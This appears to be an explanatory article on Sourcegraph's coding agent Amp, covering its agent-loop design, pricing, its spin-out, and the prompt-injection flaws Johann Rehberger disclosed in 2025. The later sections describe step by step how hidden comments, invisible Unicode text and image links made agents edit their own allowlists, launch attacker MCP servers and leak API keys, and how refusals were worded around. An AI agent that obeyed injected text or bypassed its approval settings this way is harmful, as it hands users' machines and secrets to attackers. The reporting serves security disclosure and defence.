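# Sourcegraph Amp: the coding agent, its 2025 prompt-injection flaws and its spin-out

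## What is Amp, and how does it work?

Amp is a coding agent, a language model that runs in a loop, using tools to read files, edit them and run commands until a programming task is done. Sourcegraph, which makes search tools for large codebases, built Amp in 2025, and a separate company has owned it since December of that year. In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published three flaws that let attackers take control of Amp with hidden text. Amp and its defences have changed a good deal since.

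### From Cody to Amp

Sourcegraph already had an AI product called Cody. The company described it as offering autocomplete, in-line edits and a chat window inside the programmer's editor, plus a few agentic features still marked experimental. According to *Sourcegraph Cody*, an entry on the tutorial site Real Python, Cody used Sourcegraph's search to add relevant code to the model's input. The model then answered, and the programmer decided what to do with the answer.

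In *The emerging skillset of wielding coding agents*, Sourcegraph's chief technology officer, Beyang Liu (2025), told a mid-2025 conference why the company did not extend Cody into an agent. Tools of Cody's generation had a lot of machinery for choosing what the model should see and applying its suggestions to the code. A model that can search and edit the code by itself needs much less of that machinery. The team started over so that assumptions made for older models would not constrain the new product.

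Amp became public gradually. In spring 2025, Thorsten Ball announced a website in the newsletter *joy and curiosity 34* (2025). The site had little on it except a waitlist and four podcast episodes about the making of Amp. The waitlist ended on 15 May 2025, according to the dated announcements in Amp's *News* (2026).

Six weeks later, on 25 June, Kelvin Yap (2025) announced in *Changes to Cody Free, Pro, and Enterprise Starter plans* that Sourcegraph's individual plans, Cody Free and Cody Pro, would take no new sign-ups and would end on 23 July. The Enterprise Starter plan would lose Cody on the same day. Yap's reason was that models could now take on whole development tasks with more autonomy, which was the work Amp was for. The announcement directed individual users to Amp and offered them some free credit. Amp replaced Cody for individuals, while Cody Enterprise continued unchanged for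 large companies.

### The agent loop

Thorsten Ball, one of Amp's developers, argues in his tutorial *How to Build an Agent* (2025) that there is no secret to how an agent works, and he builds a working one in under 400 lines of code. His recipe is "an LLM, a loop, and enough tokens", where an LLM is a large language model and tokens are the fragments of text that it reads and writes. The model becomes an agent when it has access to tools that can change something outside its context window, the text it can take in at one time.

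A tool has four parts. The model receives its name, a description of what it does and when to use it, and a specification of its inputs. The fourth part, the function that does the work, stays in the surrounding program. A tool call is a reply in which the model names a tool and supplies inputs for it, to request that the program run it. Ball compares this to telling a friend to wink when they want you to raise your arm. Ball showed that this works even without code by telling Claude, Anthropic's model, to reply with `get_weather` and a place name whenever it needed the weather. Ball then typed in the weather for Munich by hand, and the model used the answer.

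Suppose that an online shop's code has a failing test, and the programmer types a request to run the tests and fix whatever fails. With a tool for shell commands added to Ball's file tools (Amp has one), the work goes like this:

1. The program adds the request to the conversation and sends it to the model, together with the list of tools.
2. The model replies with a tool call: run the command that starts the tests.
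3. The program looks up the tool by name, runs the command and adds the output to the conversation. One test expected a total of 90 and got 100.
4. Without waiting for the user, the program sends the whole conversation back. The model replies with a call to read `cart.py`, the file under test.
5. The program adds the text of the file. The code works out a discount and never subtracts it, and the model's next reply is a call to edit that line.
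6. The program edits the file and reports success. The model calls for the tests again, and this time they pass.
7. The model replies with plain text saying what it changed. Since the reply contains no tool call, the program prints it and waits for the user.

The model provider's server keeps no memory of the conversation between these steps, so the program has to send all of it every time. The program, not the model, performs every read, edit and command, on the machine where the program runs.

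Amp's *Security Reference* describes the software around the model as two parts, a client (mainly a command-line program) and a server that Amp operates. The client gathers code snippets and other context and sends them with the prompt to the server, which passes them on to a model provider. The model's reply returns through the server, and the client carries out any tool calls in it.

### MCP servers and prompt injection

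During the talk, Liu gave Amp a live task on its own code. Amp's settings showed a generic icon for Linear, the team's issue tracker, and Liu asked Amp to find the Linear issue about this and implement it. Amp reached Linear, a separate service, through an MCP server, which is a program that offers an agent extra tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. The search returned 50 issues with the right one at the top, and Amp then read the relevant files and changed the icon.

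The new icon appeared on one page but not on another. The second page needed a web address to recognise Linear, but that address was in a configuration that can also hold secrets and that Amp's code withholds from ordinary users. Liu told the agent about the missing icon and left it to investigate. The agent used an existing mechanism that passes on only the non-secret fields. Liu looked over the changes and thought they were roughly right, but the talk ended before anyone merged them.

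MCP servers can be remote or local, and a local one runs as code on the user's machine. According to the October 2025 edition of Amp's owner's manual, users list their servers under `amp.mcpServers` in Amp's settings file.

Tools add issue text, web pages, test output and source files to the same conversation as the user's request, and as Ball points out, everything reaches the model as strings. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if its user had written it. If `cart.py` had contained a comment telling AI agents to delete the failing test, the model would have received it in step 5 along with the code. A model that obeyed would have issued another tool call, and the program could not have determined from the call's format whether the instruction came from the user or the file.

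The retrieved text of the *Security Reference* on Amp's website opens with instructions to language models on how to describe Amp: avoid marketing language, be casual, mention the product's four principles and give sample prompts. These instructions are harmless, but they reach a model the same way a prompt-injection attack would, inside a page that someone wanted the model to read for another purpose. Researchers who collect the page should treat the instructions as text and not follow them.

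### The design of 2025

The first of four principles in the October 2025 manual is that Amp does not limit token use. Liu argued that a provider charging a flat $20 a month, like a gym, gains when customers use less, and that the easiest way for it to save money is to run a weaker model, which wastes the programmer's time. Liu thought an agent's cost should be weighed against the hours it saved.

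Amp also had no model selector. Liu argued that changing the model in a retrieval chatbot mostly affects how well it answers from the context it receives, but an agent's model chooses each tool call based on earlier results, so a replacement can behave very differently with the same prompts and tools. The team therefore chose the main model for all users and changed it often. According to Amp's announcements, it was Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 29 September. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took over on 18 November, and Claude Opus 4.5 replaced it nine days later.

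The third principle was raw access to the model, with Amp as "the shell around your conversation with the model". The interface was close to a bare text box, and the agent edited files directly. Liu thought that an agent that stops to ask about a wrong edit has already wasted the user's time. Amp's *Frequently Ignored Feedback*, a page of requests that the team declines, adds that requiring approval for each edit stops an agent from using compiler errors and test results to improve its first draft. This reasoning is persuasive for edits, which a programmer can inspect and undo afterwards, but weaker for shell commands, some of which are irreversible.

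Last came a readiness to drop features, on the ground that a product built around one model's habits becomes obsolete within months.

Amp calls a saved conversation, including its tool calls, a thread. It stores threads on its server, and colleagues in a shared workspace could read them by default. In the notes titled *Amp*, Hamel (2025), an outside user, picked threads as a favourite feature because anyone on a team could resume a colleague's work.

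Long threads caused trouble, however. Liu's team found that Claude Sonnet 4, which has a context window of 200,000 tokens, got worse from about 120,000 and erratic near 170,000, though Liu gave no test results. One remedy was subagents, which are further loops with their own context windows. The main agent gives a subagent a job and receives only a final summary, so the details never fill the main thread. Amp's code search worked this way from the beginning, and subagents for other jobs arrived on 10 June 2025. The team seems to have had mixed feelings about them, since the notes to Latent Space's *Amp*, a podcast episode from that September with Ball and Sourcegraph's chief executive Quinn Slack, list why subagents are not a promising direction as a topic.

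The "oracle", added on 4 July 2025, was a second model that the main agent could call for hard questions and code review. It was OpenAI's o3 at first and GPT-5 from October.

### From the editor to the cloud

In January 2026 the team removed four features, including the agent's to-do list and the in-editor completion engine. It then dropped the editor extension, one of the two forms in which Amp had launched. In Amp's *Episode 10* (2026), a podcast of 5 February, Slack and Ball explained that newer models could work alone for 45 minutes, and that nobody needed to watch them do so from a sidebar. They gave users about 60 days' notice. Two weeks later Amp's *The Coding Agent Is Dead* (2026) set 5 March as the extension's end date.

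That post also claimed that the prompts and tools around a model were no longer the limiting factor, and that a single tool for shell commands was often enough. If so, the argument against a model selector had become much weaker, because it depended on an agent's parts having to fit one particular model closely. The team took another nine months to act on this.

Meanwhile Amp rewrote its command-line program, announcing the new version on 6 May (Amp, 2026). Users can now follow and direct a thread from a browser while the agent works in their terminal. When the context window is 90% full, the program summarises the conversation and continues from the summary. Plugins can add tools or respond to tool calls, and by default Amp no longer asks permission before it runs a tool. In *joy and curiosity 85*, Ball described the new architecture as an agent whose tools, interface and loop are each in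 a different place.

Once those parts were separate, the tools could run on a different machine from the one the user was working on. On 30 June Amp launched orbs, cloud machines that it creates to run the agent for one thread. At launch, according to Amp's *Agents in Orbs*, each had 16 processor cores, 32 GB of memory and a fresh copy of the user's code. The agent can install software there, start the application and test it in a browser. Amp's November 2026 documentation, *Orbs*, adds that the agent keeps working while the user's laptop is closed. The orb sleeps a few minutes after work stops and wakes at the next message with its files in place.

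Amp moved to a model selector in stages. By early 2026 it offered modes called smart, rush and deep, which Amp's *The Dial* later admitted were "models in disguise". In July Amp replaced them with a dial with four settings, from low to ultra, and changed the default model from Claude Opus 4.8 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Amp's *Who Cares About the Model?* reports that no users complained. The lack of complaints over a few weeks suggests that users could tolerate a swap, but it is weak evidence that the two models worked equally well, particularly because Amp had made the old modes available as plugins. In September the *Frequently Ignored Feedback* page still rejected a selector because it would require users to know which model suits which task, but Amp added one on 12 November.

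Amp's *Model Selector* explains that users now choose a model and how much it should reason, and Amp supplies a system prompt (standing instructions) and tools made for that model. Users who would rather not choose get the "Staff Pick", which was Claude Opus 5.5 in November 2026.

The oracle stopped being a separate part of Amp at about the same time. An update to Amp's *Customize Your Dial*, dated 23 October, ended the option of giving the oracle its own model. According to Amp's current documentation, a general subagent handles reviewing and planning, using the same model as the thread. Users who want a second opinion from a different model can install the oracle as a plugin.

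Of the four principles, the readiness to drop things has survived best. Amp's *Introduction*, from the November 2026 manual, promises "No backward compatibility, no legacy features", and the team has been just as willing to bring back what it removed. In October 2025 it replaced the summarising of long threads with "handoff", which carried work over to a new thread; in May 2026 it dropped handoff and brought summarising back. Raw access has also survived and expanded, since an agent in an orb has a whole machine to itself. The ban on model selectors is gone, though the staff still choose the default model.

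Amp has moved away from its principle of unlimited token use. It has sold monthly subscriptions since July 2026, and its announcement of the dial treats using a top model to fix a typo as a mistake. The new introduction omits the principle, but the block of instructions on the security page still includes it, so a model that followed those instructions would describe Amp partly as it was in 2025.

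## What has Amp cost, and why did it leave Sourcegraph?

For its first 14 months on general release, Amp had no monthly plan. Users bought credits in advance and spent them as the agent worked. The company has since reversed most of its 2025 payment rules, and much of what it now offers is cloud machines instead of tokens.

### Credits at cost

Model providers charge software companies by the token for using their models through an API (programming interface). According to Amp's October 2025 manual, Amp passed these charges on to individuals and non-enterprise teams without a markup, along with the cost of certain tools such as web search. Most new users got $10 of free usage. After that, they could spend only what they had prepaid, unless they turned on automatic top-ups.

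Under Amp's *Pricing*, from November 2026, the same rule still applies to credits. For example, if a thread uses $2 of Anthropic's models and $0.50 of OpenAI's, Amp deducts $2.50 from the user's credits. A thread could easily use both companies' models in 2025, whenever Claude consulted the oracle. At $2.50 per thread, a new user's free $10 would have covered four threads.

An enterprise would have paid $3.75 for the same thread in 2025, because Amp charged enterprises 50% more. In return, they got single sign-on, more control over who could see threads, and a guarantee that model providers would not retain the text sent to them. They also had to buy $1,000 of usage credit to start. The software directory Wyse (2026) still listed these terms in April 2026, but by November Amp was quoting enterprises a custom price.

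The cost of a thread was hard to predict because the number of steps depends on the model. This worried some Cody users. On Sourcegraph's forum in July 2025, warrenhharding wrote in *How about keeping both Amp and Cody* that they feared they couldn't afford to use Amp the way they had used Cody, and offered to pay much more than the price of Cody Pro to keep Cody. The reply was that Sourcegraph was firmly committed to Amp.

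Liu argued that flat fees reward a provider for running weaker models. The company also argued against them in *The Coding Agent Is Dead*, reproduced in Releasebot's *Ampcode Updates & Release Notes* (2026). It said it could take more venture capital and "sell $2,000 worth of tokens for $20 a month", but expected that standing still in this way would fill Amp with users who did not want the product to change.

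Some evidence suggests that flat fees suit agents poorly. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting customers use Claude subscriptions to power other companies' agents, such as OpenClaw, and required metered payment instead. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), people wanted agents that ran constantly while the AI labs were trying to control costs and capacity. But metering also creates a bad incentive, because a company that charges a percentage markup on tokens earns more when its agent wastes them. Amp avoided this with individuals by charging them no markup, but its enterprise surcharge grew with every token.

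### Free use, with and without advertisements

Amp had originally offered another way to pay. In its Isolated Mode, users could supply their own API key, a code that tells a model provider which customer to bill. Amp removed this option on 8 May 2025, a week before general release. Amp's *No More BYOK* (the letters stand for "bring your own key") gives three reasons:

- Individuals could rarely get Anthropic keys with high enough usage limits to run an agent.
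- Some users routed requests through intermediary software that was not fully compatible with Anthropic's API, which caused faults that were hard to trace.
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked well only through a service meant for enterprises, and most people's keys came from a different one.

The team expected more problems like these as agents grew more dependent on the details of each provider's API. After the removal, users could pay for models only with Amp credits.

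Five months later, Amp stopped requiring everyone to pay. On 15 October it launched Amp Free, funded by advertisements from companies that sell tools and infrastructure to programmers (Amp, 2025). Amp chose the ads based on the user's codebase but said they never influenced the agent's answers. The free mode ran on a mix of cheaper models, using providers' spare capacity, and Amp sometimes could not reveal a model's name. Claude stayed in the paid mode, which Amp now called "smart".

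At first, free users also had to share their threads for training. *Amp's new business model?* (Sawers, 2025) quotes Slack assuring users that advertisers would not receive code snippets, though Amp and the free model providers would receive thread data. Amp dropped the sharing requirement after a week because advertising alone covered the costs, and then encouraged people to use Amp Free at work.

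On 8 January 2026 the company ended the division between free and paid models. Under Amp's *The Frontier Is Now Free*, users who accepted ads got $10 of credits a day, or roughly $300 a month, to spend in any mode, including the one that used Claude Opus 4.5. Scripts that ran Amp automatically still needed paid credits, because nobody would see the ads. The blogger rselbach disliked advertising but found these ads unobtrusive and thought $300 a month too valuable to ignore.

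Amp closed the offer to new users on 10 February, after only a month, saying that support and fraud prevention were taking time away from building the next version. Existing users kept their allowance, and the company promised to reopen Amp Free when that version was ready.

Then, on 30 March, Amp removed the ads. Sales had reached an annual rate of more than $10 million, but the company had concluded that ads could not pay for enough tokens from the best models. This is plausible, since $10 million would cover only about 2,700 people using a full allowance of $10 a day ($3,650 a year) at API prices. Many people presumably used less, and Amp may have bought some tokens at a discount, but $10 million was still far too little to fund a free service for millions of programmers.

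In the same announcement, Amp recommended OpenAI's $20 subscription to anyone mainly concerned about cost, estimating that it provided more than $1,000 of tokens a month. Most existing Amp Free users kept their ad-free allowance of $10 a day until 23 May, when Amp paused or reduced it for more of them. The rebuilt Amp became available to everyone four days later. Amp's announcements up to mid-November do not include the promised reopening.

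### Subscriptions, and tokens from elsewhere

Amp began selling monthly plans on 18 July 2026, Megawatt at $20 and Gigawatt at $200. *Subscriptions, At Last* acknowledged that paying API prices had made Amp more expensive than agents with subscriptions, but argued that good models had become cheap enough to change this. Amp also wanted people to run agents in orbs, its cloud machines, without worrying about the minutes used.

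This was only a partial reversal, because Amp still did not sell tokens below their API price. The $20 plan included $20 of agent usage, and the $200 plan included $200. The discount was on the machines, with Megawatt including 750 hours of orb time a month, slightly more than the 744 hours in a 31-day month.

Subscribers could get cheaper tokens by linking their ChatGPT subscription and using its allowance inside Amp. OpenAI was now funding the kind of discount that Amp had refused to fund in February.

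On 13 September Amp also became free for people who supplied their own machines and their own model subscriptions or keys, reversing its May 2025 decision. On 10 October it added support for Claude subscriptions, six months after Anthropic had blocked their use in outside agents. On 22 October it began letting customers host orbs on their own infrastructure, free for individuals and teams. Amp could probably be more relaxed about keys by then because it had machines and team features to sell as well as tokens.

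By late November 2026, Amp offered these plans:

| Plan | Monthly price | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Hobby | Free | All product features, with the user's own model subscriptions, keys and machines; Amp's orbs cost extra |
| Individual | $20 | 45,000 minutes of orb time and some credits for models |
| Megawatt 50 | $50 | 2.5 times the usage included in Megawatt; visible only after signing in |
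| Teams | No extra charge | Shared threads, billing and permissions; each member can have a different plan |
| Enterprise | Custom | Pooled credits, spending limits, audit logs and network controls |

The Individual plan appears to be Megawatt renamed, as the price and orb time are the same. Team members can still get Gigawatt, and students and teachers have paid half the $20 price since August. According to Amp's *Pricing*, non-enterprise customers who use their own subscription or key pay Amp no token fees, though the provider's charges and limits still apply.

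Anyone who uses up a plan can buy credits at API prices, much as in 2025. Unused credits now expire 12 months after purchase. Under the 2025 manual, they expired only after a year of account inactivity, so active users could keep them longer.

Amp has also started charging for more kinds of machine. Releasebot's *Ampcode Release Notes* (2026) lists "boxes", always-on computers for running finished applications, from $18 for 30 days. Cloud Macs for building and testing Apple software cost $2 or $4 an hour.

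### Leaving Sourcegraph

Amp split from Sourcegraph seven weeks after Amp Free launched. On 2 December 2025, Kemper, Liu and colleagues announced in *Amp, Inc* that Amp would become an independent research lab that shipped products instead of writing papers. They wanted more freedom to concentrate on new uses of AI in programming, and wrote that Amp's growth had led to the separation. Twenty people signed as co-founders, including Liu, Ball and Slack. *Amp Frontier Corporation*, also by Kemper, Liu and colleagues, gives the same announcement under the company's later name.

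Slack left the top job at Sourcegraph to become Amp's chief executive, and Dan Adler, Sourcegraph's vice-president of business, took over from him. The two explained the split in a joint post, quoted in HackerNoon's *Sourcegraph spins out Amp to chase the AI coding frontier*, saying they had realised that the products had "totally different distribution engines and target audiences". Sourcegraph's customers were enterprises that wanted code search to work consistently, whether in the cloud or on their own servers. Amp was for developers and teams "who want to be a year ahead of everyone else", and it had to keep changing to suit them.

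Amp's later behaviour fits this explanation. In the eight months after the split, it changed its free tier repeatedly, dropped its editor extension and introduced subscriptions. Large companies that had signed up for a stable search product would have had good reason to object to such frequent changes.

Adler (2025), in *A note from Dan*, wrote that some developers and companies were not ready to let agents loose on their code. Sourcegraph offered them Deep Search, which uses an agent to find and explain code across very large codebases. Adler also wanted Sourcegraph to supply search to every coding agent, including Claude Code, Cursor and Amp. Selling to users of competing agents is presumably easier for a company that does not own one, although Adler did not give this as a reason for the split.

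The decision seems to have come quickly. In *Joy and Curiosity 65*, Ball expressed the view that nobody could have predicted the split in February 2025, when work on Amp began, or at its release in May. Over the following months, the team went from seeing a separate company as a possibility to feeling it had to create one. HackerNoon reported that Slack wrote on LinkedIn that the two businesses had already been operating more independently for 45 days, which would put the start of the separation in mid-October, around the launch of Amp Free.

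Sourcegraph had raised more than $200 million and reached a valuation of $2.6 billion. Five of its investors (Craft, Redpoint, Sequoia, Goldcrest and Andreessen Horowitz) would serve on the boards of both Sourcegraph and Amp, according to Sourcegraph's statement in Glassdoor's *Sourcegraph Company Updates*. The companies have not published the ownership terms, so it is unclear whether Sourcegraph kept a stake in Amp or how the existing shareholders divided the new company.

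The founders also announced that Amp was profitable, without giving figures. Amp was still part of Sourcegraph when it earned that profit, so the amount would depend partly on how the two divided shared costs. If individuals paid only what their tokens cost, the profit must have come mainly from enterprises and advertisers, or from model providers' discounts to Amp. Amp has not published its total revenue. The $10 million figure covers only advertising, which Amp gave up within four months of the split.

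### The business since the split

In May 2026 the company started Amp Labs, which sends small teams of software developers to help large companies adopt AI. In July it announced a partnership with Westpac, an Australian bank, to change how the bank builds and delivers technology. Amp is again working with the kind of cautious enterprise customer that Slack and Adler had assigned to Sourcegraph, though having a team of developers on hand may help the bank adapt to Amp's frequent changes.

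Outside figures suggest that Amp is a fairly small product in its market. The tracking site Amplifying ranked it 19th among coding agents in autumn 2026, and 16th of 40 that run from the command line. The site estimated that Amp was downloaded about 56,000 times a week from npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, up from about 50,000 in its previous snapshot. Total npm installs since April 2025 came to roughly 2.5 million. The npm figures count installs rather than users, so one person or automated system can be counted many times, and people who use Amp's separate installation script are not counted.

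Amplifying also counted 49,200 public contributions on GitHub, the code-hosting site, that carried Amp's name as of 9 June 2026. Amp adds itself as a co-author by default, but users can turn this off, and the count excludes private code, where most paid work takes place. A single project also dominated a sample of 100 public code changes from 15 projects.

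## How could hidden text take control of Amp in 2025, and what was fixed?

In August 2025 Johann Rehberger published a flaw in an AI product almost every day on the blog Embrace The Red, under the name "the Month of AI Bugs". The blog's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, of which numbers 5, 16 and 17 are about Amp. Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, got four posts, while Devin, Google's Jules and Amazon Q Developer got three each. Rehberger wanted to raise awareness of prompt injection and draw attention to vendors that did not respond to reports, according to the project's home page, *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025).

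All three attacks on Amp began when it read an attacker's text, such as a comment in a source file, and the model followed the instructions in that text. One attack could run any program on the user's machine. Another hid its instructions from human readers, and the third sent private data out through an image. Sourcegraph, which still owned Amp, fixed all three flaws before Rehberger published them.

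### Amp could rewrite its own settings

In mid-2025, Amp asked for the user's approval before running a shell command, unless the command was on an allowlist. Amp kept this list and the user's MCP server settings in VS Code's settings file, which is in the user's private folder, outside any project. Rehberger notes in *Amp Code* (Embrace The Red, 5 August) that this is usually a good place for settings because most agents can write only inside the project folder. Amp could also write outside it without asking.

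A model that followed injected text could therefore change the rules that limited it. It could add commands to the allowlist, or one entry that covered every command, and Amp would then run them without asking for approval. It could also add a local MCP server to the file. Amp started new servers as soon as they were listed there, so a single edit could run the attacker's code without the model calling the shell tool.

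Rehberger demonstrated the MCP route with a short C program that prints a greeting. A comment at the top of the file contained instructions for any AI that read it. The attack went like this:

1. The user asks Amp to explain the file.
2. Amp sends the model the text of the file, including the comment.
3. The model follows the comment and replies with a tool call to edit the settings file.
4. Amp makes the edit without an approval prompt, and the file now lists a new MCP server.
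5. Amp starts the server, which is a tiny Python program that opens the Mac's calculator.

Nobody had to compile or run the C program. Security researchers often open a calculator to prove harmlessly that they can run whatever they like. An attacker could have used the same method to steal passwords or add the machine to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that one person controls.

This is a serious problem for Amp's argument that agents should edit files without asking, because the attacker's program would already have run by the time anyone looked at this edit. Amp had a stricter rule for running commands than for editing files, but an agent that could edit the settings file could get around the stricter rule.

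Rehberger found the flaw in early July 2025, and Sourcegraph fixed it within a few days of the report. The post does not describe the fix. It recommends that an AI system be unable to change critical files without the developer's explicit consent.

### Text that people could not see

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes "tag" characters that correspond to ordinary letters and digits. Most software doesn't display them, but some language models read them as those letters and digits. An attacker can hide a paragraph of these characters in a bug report that looks to a human like one harmless sentence.

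The attack requires a program that passes tag characters to the model and a model that reads them. In the sixteenth post, Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, Rehberger names Claude, Gemini and Grok as models that treated such text as instructions. OpenAI removed the characters before they reached its models. Rehberger was not sure which model Amp used and guessed Claude or Gemini; according to Amp's announcements, it was Claude Sonnet 4.

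In the demonstration, invisible text made Amp search for an environment variable that held an API key for Anthropic's models. Environment variables are values that programs read from the system they run on, and they often hold passwords or keys. The text then made Amp put the key into a web address on the attacker's server and contact that address, either with its tool for reading web pages or by displaying an image. This let the attacker read the key and use it at the owner's expense.

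The model often refused when instructions asked openly for a key, but Rehberger found a way around this. Rehberger's later Embrace The Red post, *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, argues that refusals are "suggestions, and not a security boundary". That seems right, because a refusal depends on how the model interprets a particular request, and an attacker can keep rewording it until one version works.

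Rehberger reported the flaw on 14 June 2025, a month after Amp's general release, and Sourcegraph fixed it quickly. As far as Rehberger could tell from outside, Amp now cleaned its input, presumably by removing the tag characters before the model received them. Rehberger called this simple and effective. It stops attackers from hiding instructions in tag characters, but the same instructions in visible letters would still reach the model.

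Rehberger had also advised Sourcegraph to make Amp warn users about invisible text, watch for suspicious characters, ask before visiting an untrusted site, and close the routes by which data leaves. The post does not mention whether Sourcegraph did any of this.

Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes a similar test on Microsoft's coding assistant, in which invisible text worked several times but was less reliable than a visible comment. Models at the time often refused such text, and VS Code usually showed a warning about the characters. Rehberger expected the attacks to improve as models got better at reading hidden text.

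### Images that carried data out

Language models usually format their replies in Markdown, a plain-text notation that can include an image by its web address. A program that displays the reply automatically requests the image, which sends the full address to the server. If the address ends in `blue42`, the server's owner can find `blue42` in the log, even if no image exists at that address.

A model that follows an attacker's instructions can put private data in an image's address. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* shows two versions of this attack. For one, Rehberger reused a web page from an older demonstration that happened to work on Amp too. The page contained instructions for the AI to "back up" information by displaying an image with earlier parts of the conversation in its address. Amp only had to visit the page during a task.

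In the other version, a comment in a source file made Amp read the project's `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords and keys, and send the contents out in an image address. This could expose secrets even if nobody had mentioned them in the conversation, and the user did not have to click anything.

Approval prompts are a poor defence against this attack because the data leaves when the program displays a reply, which is not a tool call. Asking before the agent reads a file would help somewhat. But Rehberger points out in Embrace The Red's *Cline*, a post about another coding agent with the same flaw, that this does not protect secrets already in the conversation. His main recommendation is that the program should not load images from untrusted domains, or should at least ask first.

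Sourcegraph may have done something like that for Amp. Rehberger reported Amp's image flaw on 14 June, the same day he reported the invisible-text flaw. He wrote that Sourcegraph addressed the image flaw quickly, but he did not say how.

### The AI Kill Chain

Rehberger calls the pattern behind many of these attacks the "AI Kill Chain". Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action*, a post about the agent Devin, lists its steps as prompt injection, confused deputy and automatic tool invocation. "Confused deputy" is an older security term for a program tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. In the attack on Amp's settings, the comment was the injection, and Amp was the deputy because it had the user's power to edit files. Amp then invoked the editing tool automatically.

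In *The Summer of Johann*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) considers the word "automatic" especially important. Many agents try to limit prompt injection by asking a person to confirm each risky action, but an agent that can edit its own allowlist can let those actions run without asking anyone.

Willison's idea of the "lethal trifecta" inspired Rehberger's term "kill chain". The trifecta describes an agent that can see private data, reads untrusted content and has some way to send data out. It fits the image flaw better than the kill chain does, because the last step of the image attack needed no tool. It also explains why blocking untrusted images can protect data even when the model still follows the attacker's instructions.

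Cleaning the input removed one way to deliver an injection. The other two fixes presumably limited what Amp could do after an injection succeeded. Nothing in Rehberger's posts suggests that Sourcegraph made the model better at distinguishing its user's instructions from an attacker's, and in 2025 nobody had a reliable way to do that.

*Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a conference paper based on the project, criticises vendors for treating model output as a security control, isolating agents too weakly and leaving out human approval. It also warns that the industry is getting used to insecure designs while shifting responsibility to users.

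### The same mistake in other agents

GitHub Copilot had a flaw much like the one in Amp's settings. Copilot could create and change files in the project folder without asking, including one that could contain an experimental setting to turn off every approval prompt. Injected text could make Copilot add this setting, which took effect immediately, and then run shell commands. Rehberger demonstrated the attack on Windows and macOS and reported it on 29 June 2025.

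Microsoft reproduced the problem, replied a few weeks later that it was already tracking the flaw, and released a fix on 12 August. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had also reported it, and Ari Marzuk seems to have found it in parallel. The flaw is CVE-2025-53773 in the CVE list, a public catalogue of numbered security flaws.

Kiro, a code editor from Amazon Web Services (AWS), had the same flaw. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes extending the allowlist and adding an MCP server, the same two routes as in Amp. Kiro kept both sets of settings inside the project folder, and Rehberger advised AWS to move sensitive ones, such as the allowlist, to the user's own profile. Amp already kept its settings there but was vulnerable because it could write to that folder, so moving the settings helps only if the agent cannot write to the new location.

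An agent that protects its own settings can still endanger other agents. Many developers use several on one project, and Embrace The Red warns that one could edit another's configuration. A related problem later turned up in Amazon Q Developer, an AWS coding assistant. According to *MCP Auto-Execution*, by the cloud security company Wiz, it loaded MCP servers from a file in the project folder without asking. An attacker could include that file with the code, so no model had to write it.

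Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* describes a test virus that used flaws in Amp, Copilot, Amazon Q Developer and Kiro to spread between developers through shared code. Rehberger gave it a safety switch that required approval before it infected anything, and published the research after the vendors fixed all four flaws.

### How quickly vendors responded

Most of the dates below come from Rehberger's posts. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025), the slides for a conference talk that December, gives the dates for Claude Code and Amazon Q Developer.

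| Agent | Flaw | Reported in 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amp | Invisible text; images | 14 June | Fixed quickly, exact date not given |
| Amp | Own settings | Early July | Fixed within days |
| Claude Code | Data sent out through domain-name lookups | 26 May | Fixed by 6 June |
| GitHub Copilot | Own settings | 29 June | Fixed on 12 August |
| Amazon Q Developer | Programs run through a file-search command | 5 July | Fixed on 17 July |
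| Kiro | Own settings | 15 July | Fixed on 1 August, according to AWS |
| Devin | Private files opened to the internet | 6 April | No answer about a fix after 120 days |
| Jules | Invisible text | 26 May | Not fixed by 15 August |
| Cline | Images | 29 May | Not fixed after 90 days |
| Manus | Access to the agent's machine | 1 June | Unclear at publication |

Sourcegraph was among the faster vendors to fix its flaws. It releases new versions of Amp constantly, which probably helped, whereas Microsoft fixed Copilot's flaw in a monthly batch of security updates.

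Willison suspected that fixing most of the remaining flaws would make the product much less useful. This is plausible for Devin, which people use because it works unsupervised. Manus, a similar case, could open its machine to the internet without asking. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* reports months of correspondence with Manus's developers but no clear commitment to specific changes.

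The explanation is less convincing for Jules and Cline, which had the same flaws that Sourcegraph had fixed in Amp. Few users would mind losing invisible characters or images from unknown servers. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* dates Rehberger's first report about hidden text in Google's models to February 2024, almost 18 months earlier. At Cline, nobody seemed to be reading security reports. After 35 days, Rehberger complained publicly about the lack of a response, and the project closed his complaint the same day without discussing a fix.

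Some of Windsurf's flaws persisted after the project. Rehberger had reported them in May 2025, and Google later licensed Windsurf's code and used it to build its own editor, Antigravity. When Antigravity came out, Embrace The Red found that it still had several of the same problems, including data leaks through images and vulnerability to hidden instructions.

The security company HiddenLayer (2025) reported a data leak to Windsurf on 1 August and wrote again two weeks later. It too had received no reply when it published in October. Its attack worked even with automatic execution turned off.

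### What the public record contains

No Sourcegraph advisory or CVE number for the three Amp flaws has turned up. The only security update listed on Amp's website is from October 2026 and mainly concerns compromised certificate authorities. The public account of the 2025 flaws is therefore Rehberger's own. It includes screenshots, the text of one attack, and videos of the settings and image flaws. Willison summarised the settings flaw but did not report testing it.

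Equivalent flaws in other products are better documented. AWS confirmed Rehberger's findings in an advisory of 7 October, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), and named the versions that contained fixes. It wrote that the attack on Kiro required "local system access", while Rehberger argued that a remote attacker needed only to control something that Kiro read. MITRE's record of the Copilot flaw, *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which had recorded no exploitation as of 13 August 2025.

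Rehberger told Amp's users to install the latest version but did not say which versions were vulnerable, how often the attacks succeeded, or whether anyone had used them against real people. His basic findings are still credible because Microsoft and AWS confirmed that very similar attacks worked on their own agents.

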